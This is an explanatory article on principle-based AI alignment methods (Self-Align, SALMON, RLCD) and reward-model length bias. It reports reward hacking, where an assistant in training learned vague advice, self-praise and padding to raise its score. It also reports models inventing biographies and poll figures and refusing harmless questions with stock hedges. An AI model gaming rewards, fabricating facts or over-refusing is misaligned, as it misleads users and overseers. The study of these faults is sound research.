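Verbose cloning, the fourth stage of Self-Align, improved the chat scores and raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 0.57 to 0.61. But it lowered accuracy on several multiple-choice tests. Sun and colleagues called this loss the "verbose tax", after the "alignment tax", a term for abilities a model loses in alignment training.

Verbose cloning lowered the overall score on the HHH evaluation only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, or about four questions, and nearly all of the loss was in the "other" category. Its benefit is hard to measure, because a judge that favours long answers would give the model a higher score even if the extra text were padding. The TruthfulQA gain is better evidence that the longer answers were more useful, since the graders checked whether answers were informative.

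Sun and colleagues didn't explain the tax. One possibility is that the final model learned only from the engraved model's answers, so any errors from the first round of training could carry over into the second. Another is that any training towards a chatty style weakens some of a model's other skills. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) offers some support for the second explanation. In that study, researchers reduced the effect of instruction training in a range of later models, putting them partway between the base model and the finished assistant. These models did better on benchmarks that include examples in the prompt but worse on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. However, the study didn't isolate the effect of answer length, so its results parallel Dromedary's but don't explain them.

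### Invented facts and stock phrases

Sun and colleagues reported two failures of the final model. When asked about the day's weather in New York, Dromedary gave the city's population and land area. When asked who Zhiqing Sun is, it described a computer scientist born in 1966 who teaches at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Sun, the paper's first author, was at Carnegie Mellon, so the made-up biography breaks the candor principle.

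Dromedary's exemplars cover the topics of both questions. In the exemplar about Zhiqing Sun, the assistant says it lacks the information and asks for context. The New York question is also one of the topic-guided seeds. Vicuna, which had none of these rules or exemplars, handled both questions properly.

Both of Dromedary's answers begin "Here is what I know about", wording that comes from the exemplar about the alpaca's family, which demonstrates knowledge recitation. The model seems to have learned to recite facts when a question names a person or place, without learning to check whether it had any relevant facts. The internal thoughts in the exemplars included that check, but the researchers deleted such thoughts from the training data, so the model never trained on it.

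A third sample may have the same fault, though the paper does not comment on it. Asked "Can you trust Asians?", Dromedary listed percentages attributed to the General Social Survey, Pew and Gallup. It could not look up polls, so it could easily have invented the figures. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that the model occasionally hallucinates in violation of its principles, and warned readers not to treat their procedure as a definitive guardrail.

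Dromedary also hedges a lot. The paper prints eight of its answers to sensitive or strange questions, and seven begin "As an AI language model, I am unable to". The likely source is again the prompt, because three of the five exemplars open with "As an AI language model" followed by something the assistant can't do. The phrase is reasonable in reply to someone who wants to rob a shop, but makes less sense when the user asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Text-davinci-003 replied that this isn't necessary or recommended. Dromedary said it was unable to answer, and suggested checking the library for books on meditation "or by searching for meditation on the internet", with the same grammar slip as the weather exemplar. Replies like this help explain why so many of its truthful answers on TruthfulQA were uninformative.

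### An independent rerun on a smaller model

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent repeated the method on LLaMA-2-7B in *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), using the sixteen principles, five exemplars and at most 7,500 of the original prompts. Their model scored 0.403 on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, 0.701 on the HHH evaluation and 2.89 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test with GPT-4 as judge. These scores are low, but the model had about a ninth of Dromedary's parameters and less than 3% as much training data, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works at full size.

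The rerun is more informative about the stock phrases. The researchers trained the model for three rounds, and in each round the latest version answered 2,500 new questions with the principles and exemplars in its prompt. By the end, 60.4% of its answers resembled "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to", although only two of the five exemplars took that form. Dromedary went through fewer rounds and restarted from the base model each time, so its rate may have been much lower. Still, the result suggests that a pattern in a few exemplars can become more common when a model trains on its own answers.

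More varied exemplars improved the results. The researchers assembled a pool of 48, of which only five were refusals, and drew four at random for each batch of questions. This cut the refusal rate after three rounds to 23.4%. Even after a single round, the new exemplars raised the MT-Bench score to 3.97, and the resulting model beat the original version on 45 of the 80 Vicuna questions and tied on 3. In longer runs, performance improved for the first three to five rounds and then declined. ChatGPT wrote about half of the 48 exemplars, and people wrote the rest and revised them all, so the change reintroduced some of the outside supervision that Sun and colleagues had tried to avoid.

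## How SALMON trains a reward model that reads principles

Self-Align uses its principles only to write answers. SALMON, which Sun and colleagues published later in 2023, adds preference training without collecting new human labels. The fine-tuned model uses written principles to compare pairs of its own answers, and the researchers use the results to train an instructable reward model, which receives the principles as part of its input. A developer can therefore change what it rewards by editing the principles.

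The researchers wanted this flexibility because the usual remedy for reward hacking is to keep collecting human comparisons of the assistant's latest answers. Sun and colleagues point out that Anthropic updated its reward models weekly in earlier work and Meta collected new preferences every week for LLaMA-2-Chat. A small research group can't easily collect data that often, so SALMON lets it write another principle instead.

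### Scoring two answers under each principle

SALMON starts with LLaMA-2-70B, fine-tuned with an improved version of Self-Align. This model writes two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts, which are the opening messages of conversations in OpenAssistant, a public dataset written by volunteers. The same model then reads the prompt, the two answers (labelled A and B) and one principle, and chooses the better answer.

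SALMON uses ten principles, each explained in a sentence or two: Concise, Honest and Accurate, Ethical, Natural and Fluent, Specific, Educational and Engaging, Methodical, Multilingual, Creative, and Comprehensive. Only Ethical is mainly about harm. Sun and colleagues argue that this breadth lets them start from a model without RLHF training, because the helpfulness principles can make up for what that model lacks.

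The judge doesn't write out a verdict. The researchers look at the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers repeat the question with the answers swapped and average the results. For a prompt $x$, answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a principle $p$, the score is

$$s_p=\frac12\left[\log\frac{P(\text{A}\mid x,y_1,y_2,p)}{P(\text{B}\mid x,y_1,y_2,p)}+\log\frac{P(\text{B}\mid x,y_2,y_1,p)}{P(\text{A}\mid x,y_2,y_1,p)}\right]$$

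where the answer listed first is the one labelled A. A positive score means that the judge prefers $y_1$ under that principle. Suppose $y_1$ deserves a lead of 1, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, but the judge also leans towards whatever is labelled A by 0.5. It will then give $y_1$ a lead of 1.5 in the first order and 0.5 in the second, and the average is 1, as it should be.

With ten principles and two orders, the judge reads each pair 20 times, which makes about 196,000 readings across all pairs. Each reading takes little computation because it needs the probabilities for only one token.

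### Negated principles and the final label

The researchers gave each principle a negative version. Under the positive version of Concise, the response should address the task efficiently and succinctly, while under the negative version it should "circumvent directly addressing the task or providing an answer to the question".

SALMON builds each training example by attaching a random subset of the principles, some of them negated, to a pair of answers. Negating a principle reverses the sign of its score. Different principles may favour different answers, but the pair needs a single label, so SALMON takes the label from the principle with the largest score gap between the two answers.

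Sun and colleagues work through a case with three principles. They give each answer its own score, but only the gaps matter.

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | A's lead | Form used | A's lead in that form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | Positive | +1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | −2 | Negated | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | Positive | +1 |

Ethical has the largest gap. Answer B is more ethical, but the principle is negated, so A wins by 2. If Ethical had appeared in its positive form, B would have won by 2. The same two answers can therefore get opposite labels, depending on the principles that accompany them.

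The reward model scores one response at a time. Its input describes it as a reviewer and contains the user's prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the sampled principles $S$, followed by a statement that a good response should meet all the principles. The input ends with "The quality of the output is", and a final layer converts the model's internal state at that point into the score $r(x,y,S)$. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, except that the score also depends on the principles.

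The largest-gap rule is fairly crude. With Ethical in its positive form, A leads by 1 on two principles and trails by 2 on the third. Adding up the gaps would give a tie, but B wins under the rule, even though all the criteria in the input are supposed to count. This is reasonable if the judge is more reliable when the gap is large. However, principles that tend to produce large gaps will decide more than their share of the labels.

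Reversing the sign also works only if each twin is the exact opposite of the original, which isn't true of Concise. The opposite of a concise answer is a long-winded one, but the twin describes an evasive one. If the judge rates a thorough answer as less concise than a short, direct one, the procedure will label the thorough answer as more evasive. Some labels for negated principles must therefore be wrong.

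### Why negation teaches prohibitions

Without negation, a reward model could do well while making little use of the principles. Accuracy, fluency and specificity tend to occur together in good answers, so a model that learned only to recognise good answers would get most of the labels right. The principles Concise and Comprehensive sometimes conflict, but that alone may not make the model rely much on the text of the principles.

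Negation makes this shortcut fail. Suppose a principle appears equally often in its original and negated forms and decides the label each time. A reward model that ignores the principle's wording then can't do better than chance, and its average loss can't fall below 0.69, the loss when both responses get equal scores.

The negated principles also train the reward model to apply prohibitions. In the worked example, the negated Ethical principle reads that the AI "should avoid producing content that is free from offensive, discriminatory, or harmful material". Although this instruction is strange, it teaches the reward model to lower the score when a response has the property that follows "should avoid". A developer can later use the same wording to prohibit properties that are actually unwanted.

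Sun and colleagues report that including negative principles made the reward model understand prohibitions. They don't report results for a reward model trained without negative principles, so it is hard to say how much these contributed. The training also teaches the model to reward offensive answers when the principles in its input favor them, so its scores are only as safe as those principles.

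### How this differs from Constitutional AI

The preference stage of Constitutional AI uses the principles only for labelling. Bai and colleagues compared the probabilities of A and B much as SALMON does, but then trained the reward model on the prompt, the answers and the label, without the principle. That model's score is $r(x,y)$, whereas SALMON's is $r(x,y,S)$. It learns a blend of all 16 labelling principles, and nobody can change the weight of a single principle afterwards.

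Mistakes are harder to fix when the reward model never sees the principles. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. But this kind of reward model can learn about new wording only through new labels, so each revision means relabelling the pairs and retraining the reward model. With SALMON, the developer can instead add a sentence to the input of the existing reward model.

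Bai and colleagues' labels keep some information that SALMON's discard. If the feedback model gave answer A a probability of 70%, they trained on 0.7 instead of rounding to 1, and they found these soft labels worked much better than hard ones. SALMON's loss uses only which answer won, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. The largest-gap rule partly makes up for this by choosing the principle on which the judge is most confident.

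### Accuracy on human preferences

Sun and colleagues tested the reward model on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's human preference data. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the same response as the human labeler, so guessing would give 50%. In a third test, they added a few sentences of self-praise to the helpfulness pairs, calling the response helpful, accurate, safe and detailed.

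| Model | Helpful | Harmless | With self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 helpfulness reward model | 72.0 | 71.0 | – |
| LLaMA-2 safety reward model | 55.4 | 74.7 | – |
| SALMON's reward model before the synthetic data | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| SALMON with helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| SALMON with harmlessness principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| SALMON with a principle against self-comment | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
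| Fine-tuned model, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |

With a set of principles matched to each goal, SALMON scores 72.1% on helpfulness and 71.2% on harmlessness. Meta trained a separate reward model for each, using a large amount of private human data. SALMON matches Meta's helpfulness model and comes within 3.5 points of its safety model.

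However, the reward model had already reached most of this accuracy after training on existing human comparisons. It scored 71.8% and 70.3% before it saw any synthetic preferences, which added less than a point to each score.

The synthetic data gave the reward model the ability to switch between criteria. When Sun and colleagues replaced the helpfulness principles with harmlessness ones, accuracy rose by 7 points on the harmlessness pairs and fell by 13 on the helpfulness pairs. The weights stayed the same, so these changes must come from the text of the principles.

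The SALMON paper also gives some hand-picked examples of this switching. The fine-tuned model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose the best one under different principles. One user asked for a hacking forum on the dark web. Under the helpfulness principles, the chosen answer warned against illegal activity and suggested legitimate sites for learning about security. Under the harmlessness principles, it was a short refusal, and under the honesty principles, it explained that the assistant couldn't search the dark web. Another prompt asked for a review of a symphony concert. Under the helpfulness principles, the reward model chose a glowing review of a concert that never took place. Under the honesty principles, it chose an answer that explained how to write a review, starting with attending the concert.

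### A weak judge of harm

When the researchers simply asked the fine-tuned model which answer was more harmless, its choice matched the human labels only 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is worrying because the same model labelled the synthetic pairs.

The test may understate the judge's accuracy. Anthropic's older harmlessness labels often favoured evasive answers, so a judge that preferred a thoughtful reply to a flat refusal would lose points. The judge also answered a generic question in the test, whereas it applied a written principle when it labelled the training pairs. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the judge also sometimes failed to spot the more helpful answer, and they added simple bonuses during reinforcement learning to compensate.

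The judge therefore probably taught the reward model little about recognising harm. A group without the human comparisons would probably have trained a much less accurate reward model, although Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

### Self-praise

The self-praise test shows both the main risk and the main advantage of this design. With the ordinary helpfulness principles, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 17.3%. Accuracy so far below 50% suggests that the researchers added the praise to the worse answer in each pair, and that the reward model usually scored that answer higher.

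Before the synthetic training, the reward model had scored 56.3% on this test, so learning to read principles seems to have made it much easier to fool. One possible reason is that the added sentences use the same vocabulary as the principles. They call the response natural, accurate and specific, and the model may treat those claims as evidence that it is. The weakness may also have come from the judge, which scored only about 20% itself.

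Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model principles, including one that told the AI to avoid commenting on its own response. Accuracy rose to 89.8% without new labels or retraining. None of the ten training principles mentions self-comment, so the reward model was applying a prohibition it hadn't been trained on.

The 89.8% doesn't show better judgment, though, because a model could get every pair right just by marking down self-praise if only the worse answers contain it. With the same principles, accuracy on the unaltered helpfulness pairs was 69.8%, about two points lower than with the ordinary ones. The fix also depends on someone noticing the problem. Sun and colleagues found the self-praise by reading the assistant's outputs during early reinforcement learning runs with PPO, and wrote the principle in response.

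### Later reward models that read principles

One new prohibition is weak evidence that a reward model can follow any principle. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *RewardAnything* that nobody had systematically tested SALMON's reward model on unfamiliar principles. The model's weights and synthetic training data weren't available, which made it hard for others to check.

Yu and colleagues trained their own reward model from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others, covering matters such as tone, structure and style. It ranked pairs of responses correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B itself and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. When they removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy dropped to 67.4%. Reward models can evidently learn to apply principles they haven't trained on, at least with enough varied examples.

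Yu and colleagues got their best results with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached only 62.3%, below the untrained starting model. They compare the fine-tuned version to SALMON, but the resemblance is loose because their model writes out its reasoning, scores and a ranking, while SALMON's reward model outputs a single number and is trained with a ranking loss. Their training labels also came from four much stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a dependence that Sun and colleagues had avoided.

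The choice of principles matters too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) gave language models principles to use when scoring responses. Principles that the models generated themselves barely improved the scores, but principles kept only if they led to the correct judgment helped significantly. This filtering requires a set of correct judgments. SALMON's hand-written list doesn't, but it relies on the SALMON researchers' sense of which principles work.

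*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent design from NVIDIA, drops the largest-gap rule. It trains a model to predict whether a response satisfies one stated principle, and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Because each label applies to a single principle, no rule is needed to settle conflicts between several. About 35% of the training labels were "No", so the training data includes many responses that break a principle.

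Wang and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary reward model trained on the same prompts and responses. On 487 human-labelled pairs that test specific principles, such as clarity or lack of repetition, it scored 91.6% and the ordinary model scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. Its advantage was much larger, 80.5% to 64.2%, on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may look more detailed and polished than the right one. Wang and colleagues call it the first reward model of its kind to accept principles from the user without writing out its reasoning, although SALMON's reward model did so two years earlier.

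The NVIDIA model needed far more human input than SALMON's synthetic stage. Its principles came from feedback written by more than 7,000 annotators. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, condensed this feedback into short criteria. The researchers kept a criterion only if all the annotators of a response had raised something similar, which left about 33,000 of the initial 1.2 million.

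## Reinforcement learning from principles and the results of Dromedary-2

Sun and colleagues used the instructable reward model to train Dromedary-2, an assistant built on LLaMA-2-70B. They first fine-tuned the base model on its own rule-guided answers, then used PPO to raise its scores from the reward model. In their 2023 tests, Dromedary-2 beat LLaMA-2-Chat on most benchmarks, although Meta had trained that model from the same base with more than a million human preference labels. How much the principles contributed is less clear, because the researchers also rewarded Dromedary-2 directly for longer answers.

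### A shorter Self-Align

Sun and colleagues dropped two of the four original Self-Align stages for Dromedary-2. Instead of having the base model make up requests, they took about 150,000 opening messages from public datasets. A sixth exemplar, taken from the Vicuna project's code, made verbose cloning unnecessary. In it, a user asks for creative ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday, and the reply has an opening line, eight numbered suggestions and a closing line. The researchers wanted the model to learn this pattern of overview, details and summary. They also added a seventeenth principle, which tells the assistant to reply in the user's language.

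### Three principles at a time

The PPO stage reused the same prompts and added 7,500 math problems. For each prompt, the researchers drew three principles at random from a list of 14, and the reward model scored the answer against them. Seven of the 14 closely match principles used to label preference pairs. The other seven, including Vivid, Numerical Sensitive and Privacy Protection, are new, so the reward model had to apply principles it hadn't trained on.

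The new list omits three of the labelling principles (Specific, Methodical and Concise). It now has no principle calling for brevity, while Comprehensive calls for "extensive and relevant details" and Analytical Structure calls for a summary followed by numerous key points.

If the principles were drawn evenly, each would apply to 3 prompts in 14, or about 21%. The reward model would score most answers to harmful requests without the Ethical principle in its input. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues drew Ethical more often for red-teaming prompts, and Consistent Reasoning more often for reasoning prompts. But they don't list a red-teaming dataset among their training data, so the change to Ethical may have affected few prompts.

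For other prompts, the principles are drawn without regard to the task. A request for a poem could come with Numerical Sensitive, Privacy Protection and a rule against using external sources, none of which helps to identify the better poem. In Self-Align, the model chose the rules that fitted the request. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest matching principles to tasks in future work.

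Sun and colleagues trained in batches of 576 responses and usually got the best results after 100 to 200 steps. Two passes through about 157,500 prompts would take nearly 550 steps, so performance probably peaked well before the end. One would expect this if the model eventually began to exploit the reward model, although the researchers don't give a reason.

### Reward hacks and the principles against them

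In preliminary runs, the assistant learned three behaviors that raised its score without improving its answers. It gave high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own answers, and added unnecessary teaching, such as a similar example after solving a math problem.

The principles may have encouraged some of this. Vague advice contains few claims that could be wrong, so it can look good under a rule about accuracy. Extra teaching fits the rule that answers should educate the user.

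Sun and colleagues wrote an extra principle against each habit and added these to the reward model's input alongside the sampled ones. They call the additions "markedly effective" but published a measurement only for self-praise, where the reward model's accuracy on doctored answers rose to 89.8%. None of the 14 listed principles mentions self-praise, so the paper's headline total of 31 principles (17 for Self-Align and 14 for SALMON) seems to exclude these extra ones.

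The researchers present this as an alternative to collecting fresh human preferences, and writing three sentences certainly takes much less work. But people still had to spot each hack in the outputs. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that a language model might write the descriptions in future.

Fresh preferences can also correct faults that nobody has described. A labeler can prefer a concrete answer to a vague one without explaining why, and a reward model can learn the difference from many such choices. A written prohibition works only if someone can name the fault and the reward model can recognise it. For example, the Candor principle already prohibits sharing false information, but a reward model can't detect false information if it lacks the relevant facts. Dromedary-2 still sometimes invented information and made reasoning errors, and Sun and colleagues suggest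 that limitations of their reward models may be the cause.

### Hand-made rewards for length and language

The reward model's score was only part of what PPO maximised. Leaving aside the usual KL penalty, the total reward was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y,S)+c\,\frac{n(y)}{1024}+b(x,y)$$

where $S$ is the set of principles, $n(y)$ is the length of the answer in tokens and 1,024 is the maximum length. The term $b$ is a bonus for answering in the language of the prompt, as identified by an automatic tool. The researchers added it because weak assistants sometimes replied in English to prompts in other languages. They set the length coefficient $c$ to 5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning questions, so the model gained from long answers to the first kind and lost from long answers to the second.

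Sun and colleagues explain that their AI judge, which had no RLHF training, "occasionally struggles to discern the more helpful response". Earlier studies had found that both users and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer answers, so the researchers added a bonus for length as an extra sign of helpfulness. They argue that longer responses are often more thorough. Still, the bonus builds a finding about human and AI preferences into a method otherwise designed to avoid outside judgments.

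The bonus could be large. On a general question, a 512-token answer gets 1.25 points more than a 256-token one. If the researchers left the reward model's scores on their original scale, a lead of that size corresponds to a predicted 78% chance of being the better answer. On a reasoning question, the same extra length lowers the score by half a point.

In one of the paper's hand-picked samples, a user asked about superposition and how it relates to quantum entanglement. Before PPO, the model answered in about 110 words and explained that measuring one entangled particle can make the other collapse into a specific state. After PPO, its answer was about 290 words long, with an introduction, four numbered points and a summary. The new answer added a point about applications, which the user hadn't asked for, and no longer mentioned measurement.

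Other samples improved. The earlier model gave a remainder of 8 for a number divided by 4, which is impossible, while the later one correctly gave 0. When asked to speak like Elon Musk, the earlier model began with "As an AI language model" and replied that it couldn't fully do so, while the later one took on the role.

### Benchmark results

On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003. Big-Bench Hard tests reasoning, with the model either answering immediately or writing out its steps. HumanEval tests programming, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. The table gives percentages except for MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of 10.

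| Test | LLaMA-2-70B base | Dromedary-2 before PPO | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | Vicuna-33B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | – | 6.91 | 7.37 | 6.88 | 7.13 | 7.94 |
| AlpacaEval | – | – | 88.3 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 50 | 75 | 84 | 64 | – | 80 |
| Big-Bench Hard, immediate answer | 53.1 | – | 51.4 | 43.1 | 41.2 | 49.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard, written steps | 57.7 | – | 66.3 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 66.1 |
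| HumanEval | 31.5 | – | 40.6 | 35.0 | 21.1 | 72.2 |
| TydiQA | 63.5 | – | 64.3 | 27.9 | 37.5 | 51.9 |

Dromedary-2 had already matched LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench before PPO with only six exemplars and 17 principles, although the prompts came from existing datasets. PPO then added 0.46 points. Most of the gain came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score rose from 6.34 to 6.96, even though Sun and colleagues had trained the model only on opening messages.

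AlpacaEval gives a different ranking. LLaMA-2-Chat leads Dromedary-2 by more than four points, and Vicuna-33B is also slightly ahead. GPT-4 judged both chat tests, so a difference in judges can't explain the disagreement. The abstract's claim that Dromedary-2 significantly surpasses LLaMA-2-Chat is true on various benchmarks, but not on AlpacaEval.

The TruthfulQA result is better evidence that PPO improved the answers. The share of truthful answers rose from 89% to 98%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose nine points to 84%. The first Dromedary owed much of its gain on this test to declining to answer, but PPO didn't increase the share of uninformative answers. Length alone is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because longer answers contain more statements that could be false. Sun and colleagues called the 84% score a new record, but their table gives Vicuna-13B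 the same score.

Dromedary-2's reasoning and coding scores don't depend on an AI judge's preferences about writing style. It did much better than LLaMA-2-Chat on these tests, and also beat the base model on reasoning with written steps and on coding, though ChatGPT was far ahead in coding. It kept the base model's ability in other languages, which LLaMA-2-Chat had largely lost. Without results from before PPO, it is impossible to tell which training stage was responsible.

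### Harmlessness and steering

The paper's harmlessness scores come from a separate experiment in which Sun and colleagues skipped Self-Align and applied PPO to the LLaMA-2-70B base model for 20 to 50 steps. They trained a separate version for each set of principles (helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty) and tested all three on the multiple-choice HHH evaluation.

| Category | Base model | Helpfulness principles | Harmlessness principles | Honesty principles | LLaMA-2-Chat |
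|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Honest | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Other | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Overall | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The version trained for harmlessness scored 0.93, below the 0.95 of both LLaMA-2-Chat and ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues suggest that those models had special safety training, and that their own prompts came from ordinary conversations rather than attempts to provoke harm. But two points is about one question, so the gap to LLaMA-2-Chat and the gain over the base model are both too small to mean much. The 11-point drop in the "other" category, for both the helpfulness and harmlessness versions, is harder to dismiss.

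The base model, LLaMA-2-70B, scored 0.91 on harmlessness without any alignment training by the researchers, which left little room for principles to improve the score. The first LLaMA had scored 0.71, and the first Dromedary reached 0.91 after all four stages of Self-Align.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to make LLaMA-2-Chat refuse fewer reasonable requests. They removed the safety principles from their list and trained the model for 100 PPO steps, and its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95. They describe the method as effective at reducing false refusals, but the slightly higher score is only indirect evidence because MT-Bench doesn't count refusals.

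### How much a length bonus can earn

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same models for either concise or detailed answers and showed that GPT-4's judgments are sensitive to length. They used a later version of the benchmark, which compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo instead of text-davinci-003. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
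|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The corrected columns estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. To get them, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the estimated chance of winning is

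$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta n}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta n)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms capture each model's general quality, $\Delta n$ is the difference in length, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

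Asking for detail multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.4 to 1.8 for every model in the table except Alpaca. If the bonus had helped Dromedary-2 by a similar factor, its AlpacaEval score without the bonus would have been about 81% to 84% instead of 88.3%. This estimate is rough because the baseline and the version of GPT-4 differ. LLaMA-2-Chat's score might fall too, since Dubois and colleagues found that correcting for length lowered the rankings of open models trained with RLHF the most.

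Rewarding a model for length during training can do more than instructing it to write at length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, replacing the reward model with a score for how close an answer was to a target length. AI judges compared the trained models' answers with those of the original fine-tuned models, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

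| Data | PPO with a reward model | PPO with length alone | Longest of eight original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model trained on preferences. A gain like Dromedary-2's 0.46 points on MT-Bench could therefore come largely from its length bonus, and Sun and colleagues didn't test the model without it. But length alone didn't determine the judges' choices. On general questions and dialogue, the longest of the original answers were longer than those from length-only PPO, yet they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents repetitive padding, and that this may lead the model to write more descriptive answers. If so, Dromedary-2's bonus may have produced real improvement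 as well as padding.

Some preference for length is reasonable. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates a win rate into the desirability of an answer and the amount of information it contains. It compares answers of matched length so that the amount of information doesn't distort the result.

### After 2023

Sun and colleagues presented SALMON at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Development of the first Dromedary seems to have stopped by then, as repository records copied in Ecosyste.ms in October 2024 show no code changes for a year. Other groups used the idea of a reward model that takes principles as input in newer designs, such as RewardAnything and RLBFF.

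Later work on reward models mostly tried to remove the preference for length that Sun and colleagues had added by hand. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) identified severe length bias in eight reward models and proposed a correction that needs no retraining. *RRM* instead changed the training data to teach reward models to ignore features such as length and format when they are unrelated to the prompt.

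Evaluation also changed to account for answer length. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests AI judges on pairs of correct and incorrect answers that average 562 and 561 tokens, so a judge gains nothing by choosing the longer one. By 2026, papers such as *SP^2DPO* (2026) reported length-controlled win rates beside the raw ones. The correction is imperfect, though. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length raised one model's length-controlled score from 23% to 29%.

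## Building preference pairs without labelers or a judge

SALMON used its judge's decisions as training labels, even though the judge matched human labels only 54% of the time when choosing the more harmless of two answers. Other researchers produced the two answers in different ways, so that one should be better, and labeled them by how they were produced. This way, neither a person nor a model has to compare the answers.

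### Good and bad prompts

*RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) has one model write both answers under opposite instructions. A LLaMA base model receives two copies of a conversation ending in "Assistant:", where it writes the next reply. A short description goes just before the colon, such as "(harmless, helpful response)" in one copy and "(harmful, unhelpful response)" in the other. The method always treats the answer from the positive prompt as the better one.

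In one example, a user has asked how to ruin someone's reputation and now wants to make an insulting claim about a person. Under the positive prompt, LLaMA-7B generated "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons. First of all, it's probably false," followed by a warning of serious consequences for the person's life. Under the negative prompt, it generated "By all means, please do, even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim."

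The researchers also sampled two answers from the ordinary prompt, as RLAIF does. Both helped the user make the claim, and LLaMA-7B, as judge, gave one a 58% chance of being better. That label is mostly noise, because neither answer is clearly less harmful.

Yang and colleagues changed only a few words between the two versions so that the prompts would differ in the intended quality and as little else as possible. They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, modelled on the 16 labelling principles in Constitutional AI, plus one pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines. They took about 40,000 conversations each for harmlessness and helpfulness from Anthropic's human preference data, and the story premises from the internet. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLAIF.

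### RLCD against AI labels

The researchers trained LLaMA-7B in every test, but they generated the preference pairs with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. For each task, annotators rated 200 pairs of answers, with one answer from the RLCD model and the other from a model trained on AI-labelled pairs. The two scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. GPT-4 compared another 1,000 pairs per task. The table gives RLCD's average human score and the share of GPT-4 comparisons it won.

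| Task | 7B pairs, humans | 7B pairs, GPT-4 | 30B pairs, humans | 30B pairs, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 84.8% | 4.71 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 | 85.4% | 4.51 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 | 78.5% | 4.76 | 35.9% |

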